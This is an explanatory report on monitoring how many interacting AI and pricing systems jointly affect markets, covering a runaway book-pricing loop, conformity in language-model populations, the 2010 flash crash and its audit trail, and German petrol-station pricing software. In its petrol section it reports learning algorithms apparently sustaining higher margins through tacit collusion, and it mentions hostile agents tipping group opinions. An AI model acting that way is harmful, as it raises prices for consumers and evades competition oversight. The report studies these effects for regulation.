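# Monitoring the combined effects of many interacting AI systems in an economy

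## Why testing each AI system does not show what they do together

Monitoring the combined effects of AI systems means gathering records from many of them, across different firms and users, to learn how they jointly affect an economy. In evaluation, the more established practice, a developer or outside tester gives one system a set of tasks and scores the results. Evaluation alone is not enough because AI systems now act on prices, text, advice and orders that other AI systems produce. A system can pass every test its maker devises and still contribute to a price spiral or a rush of identical orders, because these result from the combined behavior of several systems.

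Long before generative AI, engineers in industries with hazardous materials assessed the safety of a whole system by working out how each component could fail and combining the results. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, explain that this approach suited constrained processes but fails where software and people interact freely. Their own scheme for AI keeps tests of a model's capabilities, which they call critical but insufficient, and adds evaluations of how people use the model and how it affects society. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use the term emergent behaviour for behaviour that arises from interactions between a system's parts and cannot be deduced from the individual parts. They add that a system can behave badly even when every part behaves well.

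### Agents, and how one reaches another

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as buying, writing files or sending messages, with little human direction. Many current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to generate more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes such an agent as repeating a cycle in which it plans a step towards its task, acts through its tools and observes the result. Some of what it observes is the output of other programs, including other AI systems.

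Reid and colleagues use "link" to mean any channel through which one agent affects another. For example, a seller's program reads a rival's price and changes its own. A model writes a product description, and another model summarises it for a shopper. One buyer's agent places an order, which reduces the stock that every other buyer's agent sees. An agent calls an outside tool, such as a market data feed, and acts on the result. These links can form without anyone designing them. After talking to firms in mid-2026, the Australian team had not yet seen one that deliberately connected agents across several business functions, but agents working for different employees could already affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

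System-level data covers many AI systems and the links between them. For every action, it would have to record which system acted, who ran it, which underlying model it used, when it acted, what input it responded to, and what followed. Ordinary business records contain some of this. A sales ledger has the order and its time, but not the quoted price or the review that prompted it. Without that input, an investigator cannot tell whether two systems influenced each other or merely acted at the same time.

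### Two sellers and a book about flies

A small case from 2011 shows the mechanism, though it involved simple pricing programs rather than AI agents. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his laboratory went to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established traders with thousands of customer ratings. By the next day, both their prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

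Eisen worked out the pattern by reloading the page. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules have an ordinary commercial reason. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was counting on its better ratings to attract an order, after which it would buy the book elsewhere and keep the difference.

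Suppose a tester had examined each program alone, with the rival's price fixed at $100. profnath's program would have posted $99.83 and stayed there. bordeebook's would have posted $127.06 and stayed there. The trouble starts when each output becomes the other's input, which makes a feedback loop. One full round then multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

This factor is the loop gain. If the gain is below 1, a disturbance shrinks on every trip round the loop. At a gain of 0.5, about a thousandth of it remains after ten trips. If the gain is above 1, the disturbance grows until something outside the loop stops it.

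The published prices fit this arithmetic closely. bordeebook's copy was first listed at $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten rounds multiply that by 10.78, giving $23.7 million, and the peak on 18 April was $23,698,655.93. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, so the ten rounds took ten days. If the spiral began from a price near $100, it needed about 42 earlier rounds. At one a day, it may have run for six weeks before anybody looked.

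The size of the 27 per cent markup determined only how fast the price rose. Against profnath's rule, any markup above about 0.17 per cent pushes the gain past 1. With a markup of 1 per cent, the price would still have doubled about every twelve weeks. Against a rival whose price stayed fixed, a 27 per cent markup would have done no harm.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Four days later Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price was climbing again and had reached $237.19. The two original rules do not yield exactly that figure, so someone may have changed a setting.

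Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A price ceiling in either one would have ended the spiral, so a safeguard in one system can contain a loop that testing that system alone does not reveal. The loop was also very easy to observe because it involved only two programs, their prices were public, each changed its price once a day, and the ratios held to several digits. Eisen thought the pattern might have been harder to work out with more than two sellers.

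### Loops without a formula

Researchers can't predict how a group of language models will behave by multiplying two factors, so they run the group and observe it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both scored if the names matched. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. The instructions didn't mention a group, yet every population settled on one shared name. In a version with only two names, the agents showed no preference in their first round, but the populations still favoured one particular name.

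The cause was how the agents responded to experience. After one history of mismatches, an agent chose the name M with probability 0.848, but after the same history with the names swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.451. Testing an agent with no history misses this asymmetry. A tester could find it in a single agent, but only by presenting the histories that interaction produces.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, went further and fitted a formula. They showed each agent the current opinions of the rest of its group, asked it to choose between two opposing opinions, and repeated this for nine models and a hundred pairs of opinions. If m is the balance of opinion, from −1 to +1, the chance of choosing the first opinion comes out close to

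P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where h is the model's own leaning and β is the pull of the majority. When β is large and h is small, a group that starts with a majority against its leaning stays there. For one model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in that region. The paper calls the result collective misalignment, which is a strong name for it: the term covers any group stuck on the opposite of the opinion it reaches from an even start. The abstract also warns that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group for good, but the example the researchers illustrate took 35 stubborn agents against 50 ordinary ones. On renewable energy, even 225 had no lasting effect.

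*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from work of this kind that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from the individual agents alone. Eisen could, however, closely predict the next day's book price once he knew both rules and that each fed the other. De Marzo and colleagues predicted which groups would get stuck from the measured responses of single agents. Both predictions also needed a fact about the connections, which a test report on one system does not contain.

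### Small correlations in large numbers

Systems can also move together with no link between them. Correlated behaviour means acting alike at the same time because of shared models, data, rules or triggers. How much it matters follows from a standard formula for the variance of a sum. Variance measures spread, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical swing. For N systems, each with variance 1, and an average correlation r between pairs,

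variance of the total = N + N(N − 1)r

The first term is the systems' separate variation. The second adds r once for each ordered pair of systems. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, so the second term dominates in a large population.

A million purchasing agents might each typically buy one unit more or less than their own average on a given day. If r, the correlation between any two agents' purchases, is 0, the variance of the total is a million and its typical swing is 1,000 units. If r is 0.01, the variance is about 10 billion and the typical swing is 100,000 units. An observer with records of only two agents would need about 40,000 days of data, more than a century, before a correlation of 0.01 was two standard errors from zero. An observer of the total could see the excess within days if she knew how much the total would swing with independent agents.

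Measured correlations between language models are far above 0.01. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their errors were, even across companies and designs. A buyer who divides work among several leading suppliers therefore gets less independent results than the number of suppliers suggests.

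These figures should be used in the formula with caution, because they measure errors on test questions rather than purchases or trades. They also depend on the choice of baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) explains that if two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither depends on the other. The measured excess agreement therefore varies with how the analyst defines independence. Spiro's comparison with people partly answers this objection, since people find hard questions hard too, but the human range comes from earlier research.

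### Six obstacles to observation

People who have tried to observe how AI systems interact in share trading, petrol pricing, hiring and elsewhere have run into six obstacles, though rarely all at once.

- No party sees the whole. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, point out that where different users and organisations control the agents, no individual party may have access to the global state of the system.
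- Records lack linking keys, the shared identifiers that let someone join separate records correctly. Investigators then have to reconstruct the chain of actions afterwards, as American regulators did after the "flash crash" in share prices in 2010.
- AI involvement carries no label. A price or a paragraph looks the same whoever or whatever produced it. Some card payments are an exception: Reid and colleagues describe a Mastercard service, available in Australia since January 2026, that lets the merchant and the banks recognise a purchase by an agent.
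- The data are confidential. Firms guard their pricing rules, their logs and often the name of the model behind a product.
- Collection is costly. A million systems form about 500 billion pairs, and on the open internet the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents does not yet exist. Cheaper counts leave things out; *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which covers 177,000 agent tools, gives only a lower bound because firms also build private ones.
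- Systems change faster than surveys. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that what economists know about one generation of agents may not hold for the next.

### The sceptical view

A sceptic can answer that none of this is new. Markets have always combined the actions of people who did not understand the whole, and prices made that understanding unnecessary. The sceptic can add that AI may even improve matters. Hadfield and Koh expect agents that can easily search and compare to remove frictions and bring real markets closer to the textbook ideal. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic-control problem in which the best overall result required decentralised competition. The fly book also fits the sceptic's view, since used copies were listed on the same page at $35.54 throughout and someone eventually noticed the problem.

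Hadfield and Koh state the conditions on which the sceptic's argument rests. When AI agents buy on people's behalf and sometimes choose wrongly, prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes average out to zero and are independent of one another. A shared bias towards one marketplace would break the last two conditions, and the variance formula shows that even slight dependence can keep mistakes from cancelling out. The book's price rise suggests another condition, that someone outside the loop can step in before the damage is done. Daily repricing left weeks for that, but at one round a second the price would climb from $100 to $23.7 million in under a minute.

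Some evidence also supports the sceptic's doubt that shared errors spread to people. Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and tested whether human forecasts drifted towards the models' answers. They did, but movement towards the true outcome accounted for the drift, and Spiro detected no separate influence from the models. The test was weak. It had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, it covered unusually skilled forecasters, and some of its "after" forecasts date from as early as February 2023, about two months after the release.

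## The 2010 flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American financial markets fell sharply and rebounded within 36 minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45 in the afternoon, New York time, the main futures contract on American share prices fell 5.1 per cent, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 per cent. Some shares that had traded at $30 or more sold for a penny or less.

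Investigators of the 2010 flash crash could order firms to hand over records, but they still needed nearly five months to work out what had happened in the share market. To speed up such work, regulators then commissioned the Consolidated Audit Trail, which was not complete until 2024.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates trading in shares and share options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Their staffs issued preliminary findings twelve days after the crash and a final joint report on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

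### Thirty-six minutes

The selling began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

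The group used a program to automate the selling. According to the joint report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long it took.

At first, the buyers were investors who wanted to own the contracts; high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long; and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. As the E-mini became cheap, the arbitrageurs bought it and simultaneously sold the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. These paired trades spread the selling from the futures market to the share market.

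The high-frequency traders soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The fund's selling rule counted all these trades as volume, although hardly any came from buyers who meant to keep the contracts.

A simplified model shows how that could feed back. Suppose each contract the fund sells changes hands k times within a minute, including the fund's own sale, and that unrelated trading adds a steady volume B. Volume in minute t is then

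V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

The loop gain is 0.09k, where k is the number of times each contract changes hands. If every buyer keeps the contract, k is 1 and volume settles about 10 per cent above B. If k is 5, volume settles 82 per cent above B, and the program sells 82 per cent more per minute than it would at volume B. If k is more than eleven, the gain exceeds 1 and volume keeps growing until the fund has nothing left to sell or something stops the trading. The model ignores prices and other traders' reasons for trading, so it can't reproduce the day's events. It does show that whether the fund's rule was harmless or dangerous depended on what other programs did with the contracts.

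The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 2:41. By 2:45:28, orders to buy it had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME then halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. By then, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

Individual shares kept falling for a while. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which turn into sales once a price drops to a chosen level, and there were now few buyers for those sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels.

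### Disputed causes

Many people blamed high-frequency trading for the crash. Kirilenko and three co-authors, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, tested that view in a study they revised in 2014. Their data covered the regular E-mini transactions of 3 to 6 May and included the buyer's and seller's account numbers, the time to the second, and a sequence number that ordered the trades within each second.

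These records did not identify which accounts were high-frequency traders, so the researchers had to infer it from behaviour. They looked for accounts that traded a lot on the three days before the crash but always stayed close to their end-of-day position, and found 195. The 16 busiest made far more trades than the others, so the researchers called those 16 high-frequency traders and the remaining 179 market makers. In all, 15,422 accounts traded the E-mini on 6 May.

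The 16 traders accounted for 28.6 per cent of the volume that day, down from 34.2 per cent over the previous three days. Their combined position rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. They also tended to trade in the same direction as the price. On the three calm days before the crash, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible change, than in a second when it stayed the same. The market makers instead bought while prices were falling.

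Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the 16 high-frequency traders had behaved differently during the 13 minutes of decline. Only one of the differences they estimated was statistically significant. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could reach them.

The statistically insignificant differences are limited evidence that behaviour stayed the same, because the decline lasted only 808 seconds and the test could have missed a moderate change.

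The steady behaviour of the 16 accounts also doesn't rule out that they contributed to the crash, because selling into a falling price has little effect on a calm day but deepens the fall on a bad one. An examiner who had watched these accounts from Monday to Wednesday would have found little sign of Thursday's crash.

The exchange CME rejected the idea that its contract was to blame. *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions*, an October 2010 repost of its response, describes the sale of the 75,000 contracts as genuine hedging by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio. CME also called for an end to stub quotes, placeholder quotes at prices far from the market, such as a penny. That proposal directs attention to the stock market. CME had an interest in clearing its own contract, and the manager's sound reason for selling does not show whether the sale contributed to the crash.

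Another explanation for the crash emerged almost five years later, in April 2015, when the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. The charges included spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His orders shortly before the crash amounted to bets of about $200 million that the market would fall, and he allegedly replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The transactions that Kirilenko and colleagues analysed could not have revealed this, because a cancelled order never becomes a transaction.

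CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence fits that view best. The records show the large order, the shortage of buyers, the rapid resale and the arbitrage. The rival accounts differ mainly over which of these to blame.

### Five months of matching records

The CFTC's staff finished their part quickly because a single exchange ran the whole E-mini market. By early July they had analysed its full order book, the list of all standing offers to buy and sell, and could show second by second how the offers to buy had disappeared. The SEC's staff had to find out whether buyers had also vanished from the share market and, if so, whether this happened before or after they vanished from the E-mini market.

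Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own records. The SEC's 2012 release ordering a remedy, *Consolidated Audit Trail*, describes how the staff tried to rebuild the order books for thousands of shares from existing audit trails. They could assemble the trading in one share over a given period but could not rebuild the books, mainly because they had no way to remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence.

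Suppose a broker logs an order for 1,000 shares and passes it to an exchange, which logs it under a different number. Without a way to link the two records, an analyst can't tell whether investors wanted to trade 1,000 shares or 2,000. If the exchange's clock runs half a second slow, the order may also seem to arrive before the broker sent it. The other records available to regulators also had gaps.

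| Record | What it held | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic blue sheets, which brokers supplied on request | Completed trades, with customers' names | Unfilled orders, the time of day, consistent names across brokers |
| Equity cleared reports | Daily trades and volume for each clearing firm | Customers, times, orders |
| Order Audit Trail System, run by the brokers' self-regulator FINRA | Orders and trades of FINRA's members | Trading on exchanges, market makers' own orders, options, customers |
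| Exchanges' own audit trails | Orders and trades on one exchange | A common format, customers |

Even with years of experience linking such records, FINRA could not match about 2 per cent of the orders its members sent to exchanges with the exchanges' data. If one firm reported sending an order but the recipient did not report receiving it, the mismatch stayed in the record permanently.

SEC staff eventually acquired more than 5.3 billion order-book records from the four exchanges that could provide them and merged the four sets. Testing even a small change to the method took significant computer time. The merged data covered an estimated 90 per cent of the day's trades and orders, and showed that buy orders had dried up in the E-mini before they did in SPY and in the shares of the index. That sequence supports the joint report against CME's objection, but it does not prove that the futures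 market caused the declines elsewhere.

### Following an order from broker to exchange

The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA, which had to build the system jointly, told the SEC on 15 July 2024, fourteen years after the crash, that they had fully implemented it.

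The SEC made two early concessions that shaped the design. It first wanted firms to report in real time, but later accepted a deadline of 8 a.m. on the next trading day. It also wanted every order to carry one identifier throughout its life, but then agreed that firms could use their own identifiers as long as the central database could link them.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls the resulting method a daisy chain. For example, an investor places an order with broker A, which logs it as A17 and sends it to broker B under the reference R9. Broker B reports receiving R9, logs it as B52 and sends it to an exchange as R30. The exchange reports receiving R30 and completing the trade. No firm has seen the order's whole path, so the central database matches the two records of R9 and the two of R30, then gives every event in the chain the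 same order number. If broker B reports late or mistypes R9, the chain breaks.

Errors take time to correct, so the trail is several days behind the market. In the timetable below, T is the day of the trade.

- T+1, 8 a.m.: firms must have reported.
- T+1, noon: the operator, a FINRA subsidiary, tells them of errors.
- T+2, 8 a.m.: regulators can see raw data.
- T+3, 8 a.m.: firms must have sent corrections.
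- T+6, 8 a.m.: regulators can see the corrected and linked data.

The trail therefore cannot stop a crash that lasts 36 minutes, but it can replace much of the five months of matching with a wait of about a week before the analysis begins.

The contents of the Consolidated Audit Trail also fall short of the ideal record of interacting systems. The data listed in the 2012 release cover the customer, the firms that handled the order, the time of each step, the terms and the outcome. The list has no separate entry for the program that initiated the order or for the information that program responded to. Anyone studying automated traders with these data would have to infer the type of trader from its behaviour, as Kirilenko and colleagues did.

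### Ten times the expected data

In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The exchanges and FINRA cut that to about $228 million in May 2025 and $188 million in November, and they approved about $156 million for 2026.

Volume grew even faster than cost. The 2016 plan was based on 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion in a year of 252 trading days. The trail took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 figure was more than ten times the forecast. The forecast cost works out to about $3.80 per million records, while the first 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume comes to about $1.60 per million events. If records and events are comparable units, the cost per entry fell, but volume grew enough to raise the total cost.

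Such growth can come from options. According to SEC staff, the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. One share can have hundreds of listed options, and a market maker's program may revise its quotes on all of them whenever the share price moves. Anyone budgeting for a record of automated systems has to forecast how many messages those systems will send, and the forecast for the Consolidated Audit Trail proved wrong within a few years.

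Part of the saving came from doing less to link records and keeping less data. Since 2024 the SEC has allowed lighter processing of options market makers' quotes and looser deadlines for linking records. Amendments it approved in March 2026 let the exchanges delete all data older than three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. The Justice Department charged Sarao almost five years after the crash. After that long in a similar case involving shares, the central record could be gone unless someone had kept a copy.

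### Customers without names

The original plan called for collecting customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Commenters had warned in 2012 about weak controls over confidential information. A database that ties every investor's trades to a name would be valuable to thieves and would let officials look through the records of people they had no reason to suspect.

The SEC gradually gave up its demand for customers' personal details. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held.

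The audit trail still includes a code for each customer. A broker transforms the customer's social security number into another value and sends only that value to an isolated database, which transforms it again to produce the code. Regulators can then follow one customer across several brokers without knowing who it is, and must ask a broker for the name. The method works less well for foreigners, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and so end up with several codes.

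For studying how traders affect one another, a stable code for each trader matters much more than a name. Kirilenko and colleagues identified their 16 high-frequency accounts without publishing who owned them. In 2025, the exchanges and FINRA asked for comments on dropping the codes to save money. Industry members replied that regulators would then send brokers more requests for information, and the New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that it needed the codes for its own regulatory work.

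### Who pays, and whether to keep it

In September 2023 the SEC approved a way to split the audit trail's cost between the exchanges and FINRA on one side and brokers on the other. The American Securities Association challenged the funding order, and on 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down and sent the matter back to the SEC. The ruling left the audit trail itself in place, and the operators kept it running on reserves they had collected under the cancelled order. The trading firm Citadel Securities objected to this use of the reserves.

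In March 2026 the SEC approved a new funding arrangement, under which the exchanges and FINRA pay a third, the buyer's broker a third and the seller's broker a third, based on the number of shares traded. Brokers may not be billed after 31 March 2028. The association and others went back to the Eleventh Circuit within days. A separate suit in Texas disputes the SEC's power to require the trail at all; in February 2026 the court agreed to leave it on hold until 15 July.

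On 20 April 2026 the SEC opened a review of the whole system and invited comments until 22 June. Its questions include whether to replace the trail with a different audit trail or data source, whether the SEC should own the system, whether Congress should fund it, and how much regulators need the data to be linked.

The industry's objections to the trail's cost are partly about who controls it. Brokers help pay for the trail but have no vote on the committee that runs it. FINRA has a vote but is also unhappy because, by its count, four groups of related exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. SIFMA, a trade association of securities firms, calls the database unnecessarily large and complex. Citadel Securities and others want the SEC to fund the trail from its own budget, which would require Congress to approve the spending. A group of trading firms also wants to stop brokers and exchanges from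 both reporting the same order.

Requiring a report from only the sender or the receiver would cost less, but it would remove a way to catch errors. When both report, a disagreement between them reveals a mistake. The SEC has asked whether accuracy differs materially between the two approaches, and it should find out before removing either report.

The case for keeping the trail is that it has no substitute. FINRA retired its older audit trail in September 2021, and the SEC describes the new one as the only source of order-level information across markets. Blue sheets still cover only completed trades, so they can't show an order that someone placed and then cancelled, as in spoofing. Several critics accept this. SIFMA wants the SEC to run the trail more efficiently, and the investor group Healthy Markets, which wants to end the present arrangement, calls it an "essential governmental tool".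 Their arguments support a cheaper trail under different management much better than they support having no trail.

### The market outside the trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail covers listed shares, listed options and shares that trade over the counter, but not futures. If it had existed in May 2010, it would have missed the fund's 75,000-contract order, the rapid resale among high-frequency traders and the disappearance of buyers from the E-mini futures market. It would have recorded the arbitrageurs selling SPY and individual shares, but not the futures purchases in Chicago that explained those sales.

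The audit trail excludes futures because they fall under the CFTC's jurisdiction, not the SEC's. The SEC acknowledged in 2012 that its work on activity across markets also depends on data about products outside its jurisdiction. There was also a practical case for leaving futures out, since one exchange already held the E-mini's records and the CFTC had analysed them within about two months. Share-trading records were scattered, and that part of the investigation had stalled.

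The investigation was held up by the question of how the futures and stock markets had affected each other, and a complete record of only one market is not enough to answer it. If an arbitrageur bought E-minis and sold SPY, the trades would appear under an account number in the CME's data and under a customer code in the audit trail. An investigator would still have to work out that both belonged to the same firm.

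Regulators could close that gap without building a second giant database. The SEC already gives an identification number to any firm that trades at least two million shares, or $20 million worth, in a day, and the firm must pass the number on to its brokers. If futures accounts carried the same number and both markets synchronized their clocks, investigators could follow the largest traders across both. Sixteen accounts made more than a quarter of the E-mini's volume on 6 May 2010, so even a short list of firms would cover a good deal of the trading.

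## Pricing software at German petrol stations and in American rental housing

Like the researchers who analysed the flash crash, economists who study petrol prices in Germany have a time-stamped record of what happened that doesn't show which program was behind it. They could measure an effect on prices but had to infer its cause. In American rental housing, many large landlords openly bought pricing software from one company, RealPage, so journalists could name a likely cause early on. Outsiders struggled to measure the software's effect because the lease data it used was private.

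### A register of price changes

Since 31 August 2013, companies that run public petrol stations in Germany or set their prices have had to report every price change for diesel and two common grades of petrol. The reports go to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the national cartel office. Each report must arrive within five minutes and state when the new price took effect at the pump. Very small stations can get an exemption.

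The unit passes the prices to registered information services rather than publishing them itself, and these services show them to drivers on websites, phones and navigation systems, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. Researchers can use historical files from the website Tankerkönig, as *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (2026) does. The unit must also alert the responsible cartel authority if it finds signs of price fixing or abuse of market power, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a note from the German parliament's research service.

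The German authorities introduced the register partly because they worried about tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement. But the register may make tacit collusion easier, because sellers can read the published prices too. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that such disclosure gives pricing algorithms data to learn from and lets them monitor rivals perfectly.

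### Finding the stations that changed

According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Its makers say it uses a station's own prices and sales, rivals' prices, costs and market conditions to choose a price, then observes the resulting sales and adjusts. They also say most customers let it run without human intervention. Nobody published a list of those customers.

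Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore looked for stations whose pricing behaviour had changed abruptly. Clark and Ershov, two of the four economists on that study, describe the four kinds of behaviour they examined:

- the number of price changes a day
- the speed of response to a competitor's price change
- the response to shocks in the price of crude oil
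- the response to shocks in the local weather.

For each station and each behaviour, the economists tested many possible weeks for a structural break, a date at which the pattern changes. In its standard form, the test fits one statistical model to the whole period, then fits separate models before and after the candidate week. It compares the errors:

F = [(E₁ − E₂) / k] ÷ [E₂ / (n − 2k)]

Here E₁ is the sum of squared errors from the single model, E₂ is the sum from the two separate models, k is the number of parameters in each model, and n is the number of observations. A large F means that two models split at that week fit the data much better than the single model does. The week with the highest F is the best candidate for the break.

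A single break could come from a new manager or a new rival nearby, so the economists counted a station as an adopter only if its best candidate breaks in at least two of the four behaviours fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified.

Some stations could pass this test without adopting the software, because every series has a week when F is highest. If the four peaks fell at random and independently over 100 weeks, about 36 per cent of stations would have two of them within a four-week span. Discarding weak peaks would reduce that share. The timing of the breaks is better evidence of adoption. Pairs that arose by chance would be spread over the whole period, but most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

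### Separating the software from the station

Stations that buy new software may differ from those that don't. A capable manager might adopt it and also run a more profitable station, or a manager might adopt it because local competition is getting worse. Comparing adopters with other stations would then mix the effect of the software with the effects of whatever led stations to adopt it.

The economists dealt with this using an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not otherwise affect its margin. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted. Fuel brands had subsidised earlier technologies, such as electronic payment, and a high share suggests that headquarters was supporting this one. The economists then estimated the effect using only the part of adoption that this share predicts, which leaves out each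 manager's own reasons for adopting.

By this estimate, adoption raised margins (the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price) by roughly 15 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors.

### Why both stations have to adopt

The lack of an effect at monopoly stations counts against the simplest explanation, that the software just predicts demand or costs better, because better predictions should help a station with no rivals too. In a sharper test, using markets with only two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

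*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, gives more detail on markets with two stations. When only one station adopted the software, average margins did not change. When both did, average margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, which adds €1.60 to a station's margin on a 50-litre tank. The increase began about a year after the second station adopted the software. The economists interpret this delay as the time the algorithms needed to learn.

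Once both stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to answer the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fast matching removes the reason to cut prices, though it may sound like fierce competition.

Suppose two rival stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 8 cents a litre, earning €400. One cuts its price by a cent and draws 1,500 litres a day from the other. It earns at a rate of €455 a day until the rival matches the cut, and €350 a day afterwards. If sales are even through the day, the cut raises its first-day profit only if the rival takes more than about eleven hours to respond. A program that learns from its profits will therefore learn not to cut prices when the rival's program responds within minutes.

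### How far to trust the estimate

The figures have moved between versions of the study.

| Version | Behaviours used to detect adoption | Average rise in margins | Rise where every station adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 draft | 3 | 9% at stations with competitors | 28% (two stations) |
| January 2021 draft | 3 | 9% | 38% (two stations) |
| Accepted version, as summarised in 2023 | 4 | 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

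The share of stations classed as adopters also fell, from about 30 per cent in the 2021 draft to about 20 per cent. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announced a webinar Ershov gave after publication, puts the increase at 30 per cent where all competitors adopted. The direction of the effect and its dependence on rivals did not change across these revisions, but any single figure for its size is best treated as approximate.

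*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, objects that the effects in the 2020 draft were statistically significant only with the instrument. This does not refute the economists, who expected a plain comparison to understate the effect, but it does mean that their finding depends heavily on the instrument. At the big oil companies' stations, the company decides the pump price. If headquarters changed its pricing policy in 2017, with or without AI, the change could have produced breaks at many of its stations and raised their margins directly. The instrument, the brand's share of adopters, would then be measuring the policy change.

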